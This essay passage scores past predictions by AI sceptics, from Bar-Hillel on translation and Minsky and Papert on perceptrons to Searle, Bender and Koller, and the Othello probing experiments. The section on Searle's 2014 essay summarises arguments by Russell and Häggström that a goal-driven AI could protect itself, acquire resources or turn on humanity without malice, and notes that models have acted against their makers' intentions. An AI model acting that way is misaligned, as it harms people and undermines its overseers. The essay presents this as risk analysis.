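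The first big advance came from statistics, from which Bar-Hillel had expected little. In the late 1980s, as Communications of the ACM describes, IBM's speech recognition group extended its methods to translation. The group used Canadian parliamentary records, which exist in both English and French, to estimate which words correspond and which sequences of English words are common. Given a French sentence *f*, the program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). The first factor is the probability that someone would write *e* in English, and the second is the probability that *f* would be its French translation. The calculation doesn't use the size of a playpen, so such a program could translate "pen" correctly only if the playpen meaning was common in its training text or the nearby words happened to favour it. Google put a statistical system online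 in 2006 and began replacing it with neural networks in 2016.

Large language models interpret "pen" as a playpen, presumably because they learned the relevant facts from their training text. Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs such knowledge but wrong that no program could acquire it. Weaver was also partly right, because the surrounding words are enough to identify a word's meaning if the machine has already learned from a vast number of other sentences.

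By Bar-Hillel's own standard, machines have now caught up in at least some languages. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined an annual competition in which annotators mark the errors in human and machine translations. In 2022 and 2023 a human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 the best program beat the human translations in all three pairs: English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. Those human translations had errors in between 19% and 42% of their segments, so the result does not show that programs beat the best translators, but Bar-Hillel had said that he was comparing averages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the next year's competition, is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", which suggests that the organisers thought the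 old tests were no longer useful.

Bar-Hillel had also offered to concoct Russian sentences that would defeat any translation program of his day or the near future. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a large scale in *Last Translation Benchmark*, collecting 3,456 examples that most leading programs get wrong. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The programs used a feminine word for "nurse" in Czech, although the record makes it clear that the nurses are men. This is very close to the pen problem. On a particularly hard subset, the best model passed about 42% of the examples and the human translators passed nearly all of them. However, the project accepted an example only if most of the models failed it and the contributor's own translation passed. Sentences like Bar-Hillel's still exist, but people now have to search for them, since contributors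 needed about ten attempts for each accepted example.

The same project supports one of Bar-Hillel's warnings. In 1960, some groups were willing to settle for a program that always produced smooth text and was right about 95% of the time. Bar-Hillel thought this dangerous because readers would have few clues to which sentences were wrong. He preferred clumsy output that left the doubtful choices visible. Zouhar and colleagues had fluent bilinguals score a sample of translations, then score them again with a list of the specific mistakes to look for. The average score fell from 77 to 68 out of 100 for the best model's translations and rose from 81 to 91 for the human ones. Even bilingual readers had at first overrated the machine translations, and most users of translation software can read only one of the two languages.

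### A theorem and a guess

Marvin Minsky had worked on neural networks before he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The book analyses machines like Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, whose Mark I version had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs.

The simplest such machine has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. Suppose someone wants it to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The weights then have to meet four conditions:

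- For inputs 0 and 0 the output must be 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- For inputs 1 and 0 the output must be 1, so *w*₁ > *t*.
- For inputs 0 and 1 the output must be 1, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- For inputs 1 and 1 the output must be 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any.

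Exclusive-or is the smallest case of a more general problem. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) lists it with parity (whether the number of black pixels is odd) and connectedness (whether a figure is all in one piece). Minsky and Papert allowed their machine detectors that each combine several pixels before the weighting, and proved that parity still requires at least one detector connected to every pixel. Parity depends only on *m*, the number of black pixels, so one can average the weighted total over all rearrangements of the pixels. If no detector is connected to more than *k* pixels, this average is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. For a picture with *n* pixels, the polynomial must cross the threshold as *m* goes from 0 to 1, again from 1 to 2, and so on up to *n*. That makes *n* crossings, which require a degree of at least *n*, so *k* must be *n*. Rosenblatt's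 camera had 400 pixels, so some detector would need wires to all 400.

This theorem still stands, but it doesn't apply to networks with another layer. Such a network can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit detects that at least one input is on, a second detects that both are, and an output unit fires when the first is active and the second is not. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody had a good way to train such a network. They wrote that in their "intuitive judgment" the extension to many layers would be "sterile", and they asked other researchers to confirm or reject this.

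The method that became famous in 1986 replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, which makes it possible to work back from the output and calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The method then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Rosenblatt's procedure was certain to find suitable weights for a single layer if they existed. The new method had no such guarantee, but it worked in practice. In the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert still doubted that it would work on large problems, but it is now used to train every large language model.

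To their credit, Minsky and Papert had labelled the guess as a guess. Many readers didn't distinguish it from the proof, and by the 1980s neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks, according to Communications of the ACM. Both men also worked on symbolic AI, which competed with Rosenblatt's approach for money and students.

### Levy's bet

In August 1968, at a meeting of AI researchers in Edinburgh, John McCarthy lost a game of chess to David Levy and remarked that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, the Scottish champion, who also taught programming, bet £500 that no program would win a match against him by August 1978. McCarthy and Donald Michie each took half of the bet. Others, including Papert, joined later and brought the total to £1,250.

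A claim like this needs almost no interpretation, because it specifies the event, the date and who pays. It also gives some indication of Levy's confidence. The bet was at even money, so if he thought a program had a probability *p* of beating him, he expected to gain (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* for each pound he staked, which is positive only if *p* is below one half. The bet doesn't show how far below one half his estimate was.

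Levy's main reason was that programs played at the level of ordinary amateurs and would have to improve enormously to challenge a master. They had improved by 1978, when he played Northwestern University's Chess 4.7, but he still won 3½ to 1½, losing one game. In 1989 Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, beat him 4–0. Levy's success is only modest evidence of foresight, because someone who always bet against computers would have won the money too. Still, he disagreed with three people who knew far more about AI, and he was right.

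Levy was less careful in his predictions when he had no money at stake. In *Chess and Computers* (1976), he correctly predicted that he would win his bet even if it ran for another ten years. But he also suggested that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, and Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion 21 years later.

### Misleading names and a coming winter

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher trained at MIT, published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* in 1976. He complained that his colleagues would call part of a program UNDERSTAND and then start to believe that it understood. He advised renaming it something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still found it convincing. He thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused much needless excitement about a program that solved puzzles, and proposed "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. He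 also objected to researchers publishing papers about programs they had never finished.

McDermott was right about the General Problem Solver, which researchers had already abandoned. His advice is not a forecast, but it remains a good test of whether a program's reputation rests on its name or on what it can do. People still make the complaint behind it. Communications of the ACM cites the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who objects to verbs such as "learn" and "understand" and would have preferred to call the field "applied statistics". But a large language model renamed G0034 will still translate the story about John's toy box, so it passes McDermott's test.

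By 1984 there was much more money in AI, and some researchers were worried. Histories of the field usually credit Roger Schank and Minsky with warning businesses that year that the enthusiasm was out of control and disappointment would follow. McDermott gave the most detailed version of the warning when he introduced a panel on the subject at the annual American AI conference. He imagined a scenario in which, within five years, the Pentagon's computing programme and Japan's Fifth Generation project failed, the start-ups went bankrupt, and researchers renamed their projects to get funding. Some people were already calling this an "AI winter". McDermott called it a worst case and said he did not think even a milder version was likely.

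A milder version of this happened. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, partly because cheaper general-purpose machines had caught up, and the Pentagon's research agency cut its AI spending soon afterwards. Investors stopped backing AI start-ups. Companies continued some of the work under other names, and in the 1990s the rules of expert systems came back as "business logic". But a historical article in Communications of the ACM found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established academics left in large numbers.

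Schank and Minsky's warning soon proved right. It deserves more credit than a generic prediction that a boom will end, because they gave it two years before conference attendance peaked, and because Schank had founded an AI company and stood to lose if the warning came true. McDermott gave a better description than they did, but his forecast was less accurate.

### Winograd's change of mind

Terry Winograd, whose program about toy blocks had impressed Lighthill, spent much of the 1970s looking for a more general way to represent knowledge in a computer. He became dissatisfied with the results, and had regular discussions with Dreyfus and Searle in Berkeley. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean government minister, published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*.

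Winograd and Flores argued that people understand language against a background of shared life that nobody can fully spell out. In one of their examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the aubergine. The answer is true but doesn't help someone who is thirsty. A programmer could add a rule to exclude vegetables, but there would always be another purpose that the rules didn't cover. They concluded that programs could handle language only in narrow areas whose terms people had fixed beforehand, and that nobody could build a machine that behaved intelligently.

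Winograd and Flores's argument was sound as a criticism of hand-written rules, and no program built on such rules ever worked outside its narrow area. But it failed as a claim about machines in general, since language models asked whether there is water in the refrigerator readily take the question to be about something to drink. Winograd and Flores also held that using language means making commitments, for which a machine cannot be responsible, and no test of a program's abilities could settle that claim.

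### Did technical standing help?

Of the fourteen claims by insiders in the table below, nine held up, compared with five of the nineteen made by Dreyfus and Lighthill. This comparison means little, because the counts depend on how one divides up what people said and on which remarks people remembered. One of the nine is also a mathematical proof, which was very unlikely to turn out wrong.

Technical knowledge seems to have helped critics say something specific. Bar-Hillel identified learning and storage as what was missing, while Dreyfus considered learning and rejected it. Only people who could do the mathematics could have shown exactly what a single-layer network cannot compute. But when Bar-Hillel and Winograd went beyond the methods they knew and made claims about machines in general, they were as wrong as Dreyfus. Lighthill did better than Bar-Hillel on translation, despite knowing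 far less about it, because he refused to make predictions beyond the end of the century.

Sceptics who worked in the field were usually opposed by others who worked in it. McCarthy and Michie lost their bets with Levy, and Yngve, who had the same job at MIT as Bar-Hillel, drew a different conclusion from the same difficulties. So people could not have judged which side to believe from technical standing alone. The insiders were also not all independent of outside critics. Winograd knew his program's limits first-hand, but he took part of his explanation from Dreyfus, so his agreement with Dreyfus should count for less than if he had reached it alone.

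In the table, "foreseeable future" means at most thirty years and "immediate prospect" about ten.

| Claim | Horizon | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fully automatic, high-quality translation in the foreseeable future (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | To 1990 | Held up | No general system came close by then |
| Such translation is unattainable altogether (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | None | Failed | Programs beat human translations in three language pairs in 2024 |
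| Machines that cannot learn will never translate well (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | None | Held up | Every system that translates well was trained on text |
| Smooth but unreliable output will hide its errors (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | None | Held up | Bilinguals overrated fluent mistakes in 2026 |
| Computers with human editors can compete within three to five years (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | To 1965 | Failed | Edited output was slower and dearer |
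| No machine translation of general scientific text in immediate prospect (ALPAC, 1966) | To 1976 | Held up | Programs still needed editors |
| One layer cannot compute exclusive-or or, with limited detectors, parity (Minsky and Papert, 1969) | None | Held up | Proof |
| Networks with many layers will prove sterile (Minsky and Papert, 1969) | None | Failed | Cheque reading in the 1990s, then language models |
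| No program will beat Levy in a match (Levy, 1968) | To August 1978 | Held up | He won 3½–1½ |
| An electronic world champion is science fiction (Levy, 1976) | None | Failed | Deep Blue in 1997 |
| The General Problem Solver's name promised more than the program could do (McDermott, 1976) | None | Held up | It solved only puzzles and similar formal problems |
| Disappointment will follow the AI boom (Schank and Minsky, 1984) | About five years | Held up | The market collapsed from 1987 |
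| Hand-written programs will handle language only in narrow areas (Winograd and Flores, 1986) | None | Held up | None ever managed more |
| Nobody can build a machine that exhibits intelligent behaviour (Winograd and Flores, 1986) | None | Failed | Language models hold conversations, write software and prove theorems |

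## Has Searle's argument about understanding been tested?

Searle's 1980 argument is even harder to test than Winograd and Flores's claim about commitments, because he assumed from the start that the program would pass every test. In 2014 he used the same argument to conclude that superintelligent machines would be no danger by themselves, a conclusion that events could contradict. Other sceptics have used similar arguments to predict what machines will be unable to do, and their more specific predictions have mostly been wrong.

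### The room and the replies

Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what characters to pass back out. The rules identify every character by its shape alone. Searle doesn't know what the people outside call all this. To them, the first batch is a script, meaning background knowledge of the kind that Schank's program had about restaurants. The second batch is a story, and the third is a set of questions. The rules are the program, and the characters Searle passes out are answers.

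Eventually the rules become so good, and Searle so skilled at following them, that his Chinese answers read like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he does understand, and to people outside, both sets of answers look equally good. But he produces the Chinese answers by carrying out the whole program himself, as a computer would, and doesn't understand a word of them. From this he concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

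Some AI researchers replied that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle called this the systems reply. He answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle thought the only reason to say that some subsystem inside him understood it was that the answers were right, and whether right answers show understanding was the point in dispute. By that standard, he argued, his stomach might understand things too, since one can also describe digestion as information processing.

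Searle is right that correct answers don't prove that a program understands. But imagining that the man in the room memorises the rules doesn't prove that it lacks understanding, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. The parts of the brain that judge distance solve geometrical problems that the person may never have studied. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the argument relies on intuitions about the room, and that people who don't share them have no reason to accept it. Those intuitions may be unreliable at the scale of a modern program. GPT-3 needs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 175 billion weights to produce a single word or piece of a word. A man doing one of these operations every second would take about 11,000 years. Nobody has any experience from which to judge whether such a process could produce understanding, although its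 slowness doesn't refute Searle.

The robot reply was to put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle said that this conceded his main point, since it added a connection with the world to the symbols. He also thought it would not help, because if he sat inside the robot, he would not know that some of the characters he received might come from the camera, or that some he passed out might move the legs. Others suggested a program that simulates every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the program with a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, one for each connection between the cells. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. When he restated his argument in Scientific American in 1990, he added a gymnasium full of people who carry out the operations of a neural network by hand, so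 he had rejected the idea that neural networks understand long before anyone could chat with one.

Searle believed that machines can think. People are machines, he wrote, and an artificial machine with nerve cells enough like ours could think too, as might one with quite different chemistry. He denied only that anything could think just because it runs the right program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his wider target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the job it does, whatever it is made of. He also accepted that if a robot behaved like a person, we could not resist crediting it with a mind until we learned that it ran on a program. A chatbot's performance therefore cannot settle whether he was right.

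### Three predictions drawn from the paper

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless extracted three predictions from Searle's argument in 2014. One was that if symbols and meaning differ, philosophical progress on the difference might help people design better AI. Searle had mocked McCarthy for writing that thermostats have beliefs, and knowing what a thermostat lacks might well help an engineer. Armstrong and colleagues counted this prediction as correct because the field had moved away from symbolic AI. That seems generous, since researchers moved mainly because other methods worked better, and language models owe more to data, faster chips and better training than to any theory of meaning. Linguists in the 1950s did contribute the idea that the words surrounding a word reveal a lot about its meaning, but Searle would have called that a fact about symbols. In any case, a prediction that something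 "may help" cannot be scored.

They also took Searle to imply that supporters of symbolic AI were wrong to credit simple programs with understanding and would not succeed. The forecast of failure proved correct, but Searle deserves little credit for it because his argument applies equally to every program and gives no reason to expect neural networks to do better. Dreyfus had already given reasons why hand-written rules in particular would fail.

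The remaining prediction was about two teams competing to pass Turing's test, one using ordinary programming and the other brain-like components. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that understanding is harder to imitate without having it, so Searle's view implies that the team with brain-like components has the advantage, all else being equal. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge.

Programs have since done very well on the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once and then decide which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people judged it to be the person 73% of the time.

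This supports the prediction only if neural networks count as brain-like. Their designers borrowed the idea of weighted connections from the brain, and networks did beat hand-written rules. But GPT-4.5 is a program running on ordinary chips, and Searle thought that even a perfect simulation of nerve cells would leave out what matters. By his standard, the brain-like team is the one working with something like living tissue, and it is a long way behind. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 nerve cells in a dish had got better at the video game Pong. Far more money has gone into ordinary computing, so the two approaches have not had an equal chance and the prediction is undecided. The assumption behind it looks weaker, because either programs can understand after all or a machine can converse convincingly without understanding.

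### Does a dangerous machine need motives?

In October 2014 Searle published "What Your Computer Can't Know" in The New York Review of Books. The essay reviewed books including *Superintelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines much more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Searle answered that superintelligent computers killing us "all by themselves" was "not a real danger".

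*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Searle's reasoning. Searle wrote that if we are worried about a malicious superintelligence, the malice has to be real. He argued that real malice requires consciousness, which computers lack. In his view, even Deep Blue did not literally play chess, because it wasn't conscious of playing. He allowed that a person could program robots to kill every human they recognised, but he thought it unrealistic that computers would set out to do this on their own.

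The weak point in Searle's argument is its assumption that the danger comes from malice, which Bostrom had not claimed. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence left open whether it would be conscious, and he said in a footnote that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" (thoughts that are really about something) seemed irrelevant to his concerns. Searle himself granted that appropriate behaviour is enough to fly aircraft, drive cars and win at chess. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replied that computers doing such jobs are plainly dangerous, and that Google had worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe without asking whether they were conscious.

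The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained at the time how a machine could cause harm without malice. Suppose a machine sets several quantities, but its designers gave it a goal that depends on only some of them. It will often push the others to extremes, because nothing in the goal counts against doing so. If people care about one of those other quantities, the result may be terrible even though the machine did exactly what it was asked. Russell also expected any sufficiently capable system to protect itself and acquire resources, since both would help it complete its task.

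MIRI gives a small, real-world example of harm without intent. In 2012, faulty code in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American firm, made millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million.

Searle accepted in 1980 that a program could match everything a Chinese speaker does, and he gave no reason why it could not also match what a determined enemy does. A defender of Searle might say that a real enemy would adapt and keep going, unlike this accident, which people soon stopped, but adapting and keeping going are also behaviour.

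The mathematician Olle Häggström developed this objection most fully. His paper *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument and imagines a computer copy of someone's brain. The copy has no real desires, only structures that produce the same behaviour, which he calls z-desires. If the person could come to want humanity dead, the copy could come to z-want it and act the same way. Chess programs already do something similar on a small scale. After many games against itself, a program may develop a strong tendency to double its rooks on a particular file, although no programmer told it to, and knowing that this is only a z-desire doesn't help its opponent.

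People can also agree with Searle about machine minds and still reject his conclusion. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle criticised in the same essay, wrote to The New York Review of Books that digital systems cannot think or know. He thought the pressing problem was what they could achieve without doing either.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the same mistake in 2014, despite his technical experience. He argued that AI was a tool and no threat, because a machine would have to be "sentient" and "volitional" to intend evil. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. Models have since acted against their makers' intentions, and people could observe this without settling whether the models were conscious. Searle's inference is therefore unsound, but his conclusion about superintelligent machines is undecided because nobody has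 built one.

### The octopus and the parrot

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who count as insiders because they are computational linguists, were more willing to say what machines would fail to do. Their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it, which usually concerns something outside language. Understanding an expression means working out that intention. A language model learns only from form, the text itself, so they argued that it cannot learn meaning. They cited Searle but added that such a system would also fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

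They illustrated this with two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and pretends to be B. It can manage small talk, and when A describes a new catapult for coconuts, it can pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it cannot help.

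Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. In one reply, it advised A to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six, ten and five. They argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only by predicting text. That claim was already out of date when they presented the paper in July 2020, because OpenAI had published results in May for GPT-3, which was a pure language model. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right and about 80% of three-digit ones. Current models also give sensible answers to the bear question.

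In another test, Bender and Koller imagined training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without any examples of what the programs do when run. They expected the model to be unable to work out a program's output. In 2024 researchers at MIT and Meta asked models what 800 short functions in another language, Python, would return. Code Llama, which had learned mainly by predicting text and code, answered 46% correctly. But shared code often includes checks that state the right output, and Bender and Koller had agreed that these could teach a model something about meaning. They thought a developer would have to build in the ability to recognise such checks, which nobody seems to have done for Code Llama. Still, nobody has run the test with all such clues removed, so the prediction is undecided.

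It is hard to know what would count against their general claim, because any model that passes one test might fail a more sensitive one. They also discussed translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, without translated pairs. They admitted that it would seem to contradict their claim if these programs became as accurate as others, but then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. They deserve credit for saying this in advance, but it means that any success could be taken to show that the task doesn't require understanding, rather than that the machine understands.

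Today's models are also a poor test of the octopus argument, because most have learned from more than text. Developers train them on labelled pictures, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running their code. Bender and Koller explicitly excluded such training from their argument. The mathematical proofs and other successes of 2025 and 2026 therefore do not refute the argument, but they make it much less relevant to what AI can do.

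*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the argument its best-known name. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language it has observed, without reference to meaning. Much of the paper is about other problems, such as prejudice in training data. In a later post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender explains that the phrase was about large language models producing text and denies ever saying that AI in general is a stochastic parrot.

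There was reasonable evidence for this in 2021. BERT, a Google model from 2018, had done surprisingly well on a test that required choosing the assumption that would make an argument work. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao then added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that words like "not" no longer helped predict the answer, and BERT did no better than chance. Later models are much harder to fool, but altering test questions still exposes weaknesses. In 2024 researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark to school mathematics problems, such as that some of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. Accuracy fell by up to 65% in the weakest models and by 17.5% in OpenAI's o1-preview.

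A model that only stitched together familiar phrases should do especially badly on new problems. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody had published those problems before the competition.

### Looking inside the networks

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also claims that the text language models produce is not grounded in "any model of the world". Researchers can test this by looking inside a network. In 2022 Kenneth Li, a doctoral student at Harvard, and his colleagues did this using the board game Othello, in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line.

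Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", with no description of the board or the rules. In new games, about 0.01% of the network's predicted moves were illegal. To check that it had not just memorised games, they trained another copy without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. In games with that opening, only 0.02% of the copy's predicted moves were illegal.

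Li and colleagues then tested whether the state of the board could be read from inside the network. As a network processes a list of moves, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers. They trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong. When they applied the same method to an untrained network, the probe got about a quarter wrong, so its accuracy on the trained network must have depended partly on what that network had learned.

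A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the intermediate numbers to what they would have been if one disc had been the other colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method also worked for positions that no legal game could reach. The network was evidently using something like a board to predict moves.

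Several later experiments support the same conclusion. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a much simpler probe could identify the state of the Othello board with more than 99% accuracy if it classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Adam Karvonen got a similar result with a network trained on millions of real chess games. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a network on programs that steer a robot around a small grid. The training text gave the grid before and after each program but none of the steps in between, yet a probe could recover those steps. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found numbers inside Meta's Llama 2, an ordinary large language model, from which they could estimate the latitude and longitude of places all over the world. Their estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation.

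Other experiments show how incomplete such models can be. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in New York, and it learned to give valid routes almost every time. But the street map they reconstructed from its answers included many streets that do not exist, some in physically impossible places. Closing 1% of the streets cut its accuracy to 67%. In 2025 Vafa and another group trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets well. When they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

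Othello is also much simpler than the world people talk about, because a list of the moves determines the whole board. But Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of symbols, so the Othello network counts as one and is a counterexample to the claim that language models have no model of any world. It also suggests a flaw in the octopus argument. Bender and Koller thought that without meaning the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, but a network can instead learn some of the structure behind the messages.

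None of this would have persuaded Searle, who held that information in a computer exists only for the people who interpret it. Here, the researchers were the ones who interpreted the numbers as a board. The experiment with the altered discs is a partial answer, because the numbers affected the moves whether or not anyone interpreted them. But Searle could accept this and still deny that the network was aware of a board.

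### Arguments from mathematics

The philosopher Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, argue that human-level AI is impossible. The first edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, appeared in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the obstacles would take a greater revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus. In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept their core argument and applied it to language models too.

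*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) sets out Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They say that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain and nervous system will do. But these form a complex system, whose behaviour depends on its long history and does not settle into stable averages. They argue that no known type of mathematics can predict such systems accurately enough, so nobody can build the emulation.

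Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, objects that the lack of a known method does not prove that none exists. He also asks why a machine would have to copy the brain, or be perfect, when people speak and drive imperfectly. This second objection seems decisive. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without predicting all of his moves, which nobody could have done. Similarly, a language model only has to produce one good reply, and there are usually many.

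Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines could not master language, which they considered both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI. Language models now use language well enough that this prediction has failed. The models still cannot do everything people can, so mastery of language was probably not sufficient. Landgrebe and Smith's main claim, that human-level AI is impossible, has no deadline and is still undecided.

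The physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's older argument from Gödel's theorem in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and concluded that mathematical insight depends on physical processes in the brain that no computer can reproduce. The usual objection is that people can see that a system's unprovable sentence is true only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody knows this about their own reasoning. Armstrong and colleagues note that the argument also assumes a real program behaves like an ideal reasoner that instantly knows everything its rules imply. Real programs can make mistakes and revise their beliefs, as people do. Penrose went further than Searle, because he thought computers would fall short in what they did as well as in what they understood. AI systems have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, so his view looks much less likely. It is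 not quite refuted, because it would still be true if there were even one kind of mathematics that people can do and computers never will.

The table separates claims about what machines can do, claims about what happens inside them, and claims about whether they understand. "Drawn from Searle" marks the predictions that Armstrong and colleagues extracted.

| Subject | Claim | Verdict | What decides it |
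|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Progress on meaning may help AI (drawn from Searle, 1980) | Cannot be scored | "May help" rules nothing out |
| Behaviour | Symbolic AI will not succeed (drawn from Searle, 1980) | Held up | Systems with broad abilities learned from examples |
| Behaviour | Brain-like components will do better (drawn from Searle, 1980) | Undecided | Programs are far ahead, but they had nearly all the money |
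| Behaviour | Superintelligent machines are no danger by themselves (Searle, 2014) | Undecided | None exists, but harm does not require real motives |
| Behaviour | Some mathematical insight will stay beyond computers (Penrose, 1989) | Undecided | AI has proved famous theorems, but one lasting exception would be enough |
| Behaviour | A system trained only on text will fail a sufficiently sensitive test (Bender and Koller, 2020) | Cannot be scored | A more sensitive test is always possible |
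| Behaviour | No pure language model can add three and five (Bender and Koller, 2020) | Failed | GPT-3 added two-digit numbers in 2020 |
| Behaviour | A model trained only on code cannot work out what a program does (Bender and Koller, 2020) | Undecided | Models often can, but their training text contains clues |
| Behaviour | Altered tests expose language models' reliance on superficial cues (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) | Held for a time | BERT fell to chance; later models lose much less |
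| Behaviour | Machines cannot master language (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) | Failed | Language models converse and translate |
| Behaviour | Human-level AI is mathematically impossible (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) | Undecided | No deadline, and no proof |
| Inner workings | Language models have no model of the world (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) | Failed | The Othello network used a model of the board |
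| Understanding | Running a program is never enough for understanding (Searle, 1980) | Cannot be scored | He allowed the program to match all behaviour |
| Understanding | Nothing can learn meaning from text alone (Bender and Koller, 2020) | Cannot be scored | It depends on how one defines meaning |

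## Did Weizenbaum's warnings about how people would use computers come true?

People may treat a program as if it understands them, whether or not it does. Weizenbaum saw this happen with his program ELIZA, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* he wrote about what might follow for therapy, government and private conversation. Fifty years later, there is enough evidence to check most of his warnings.

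### How ELIZA worked

Weizenbaum (1966) set out to explain ELIZA so plainly that readers would stop being impressed by it. The program scans the user's input for a keyword, splits the sentence according to a pattern stored under that keyword, and builds a reply from some of the pieces.

Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me". One pattern stored under the keyword "you" is (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. This splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reply rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where the 3 means the third piece, so ELIZA types "What makes you think I hate you". ELIZA would handle a made-up verb the same way.

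Some keywords outrank others. "Everybody" outranks "I" because someone who complains about everybody usually has a particular person in mind, and ELIZA can ask who it is. If the program finds no keyword, it makes a remark that would fit almost anything or returns to something the user said earlier. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, the user types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program had found no keyword and reused a sentence it had stored earlier, which made the reply look insightful.

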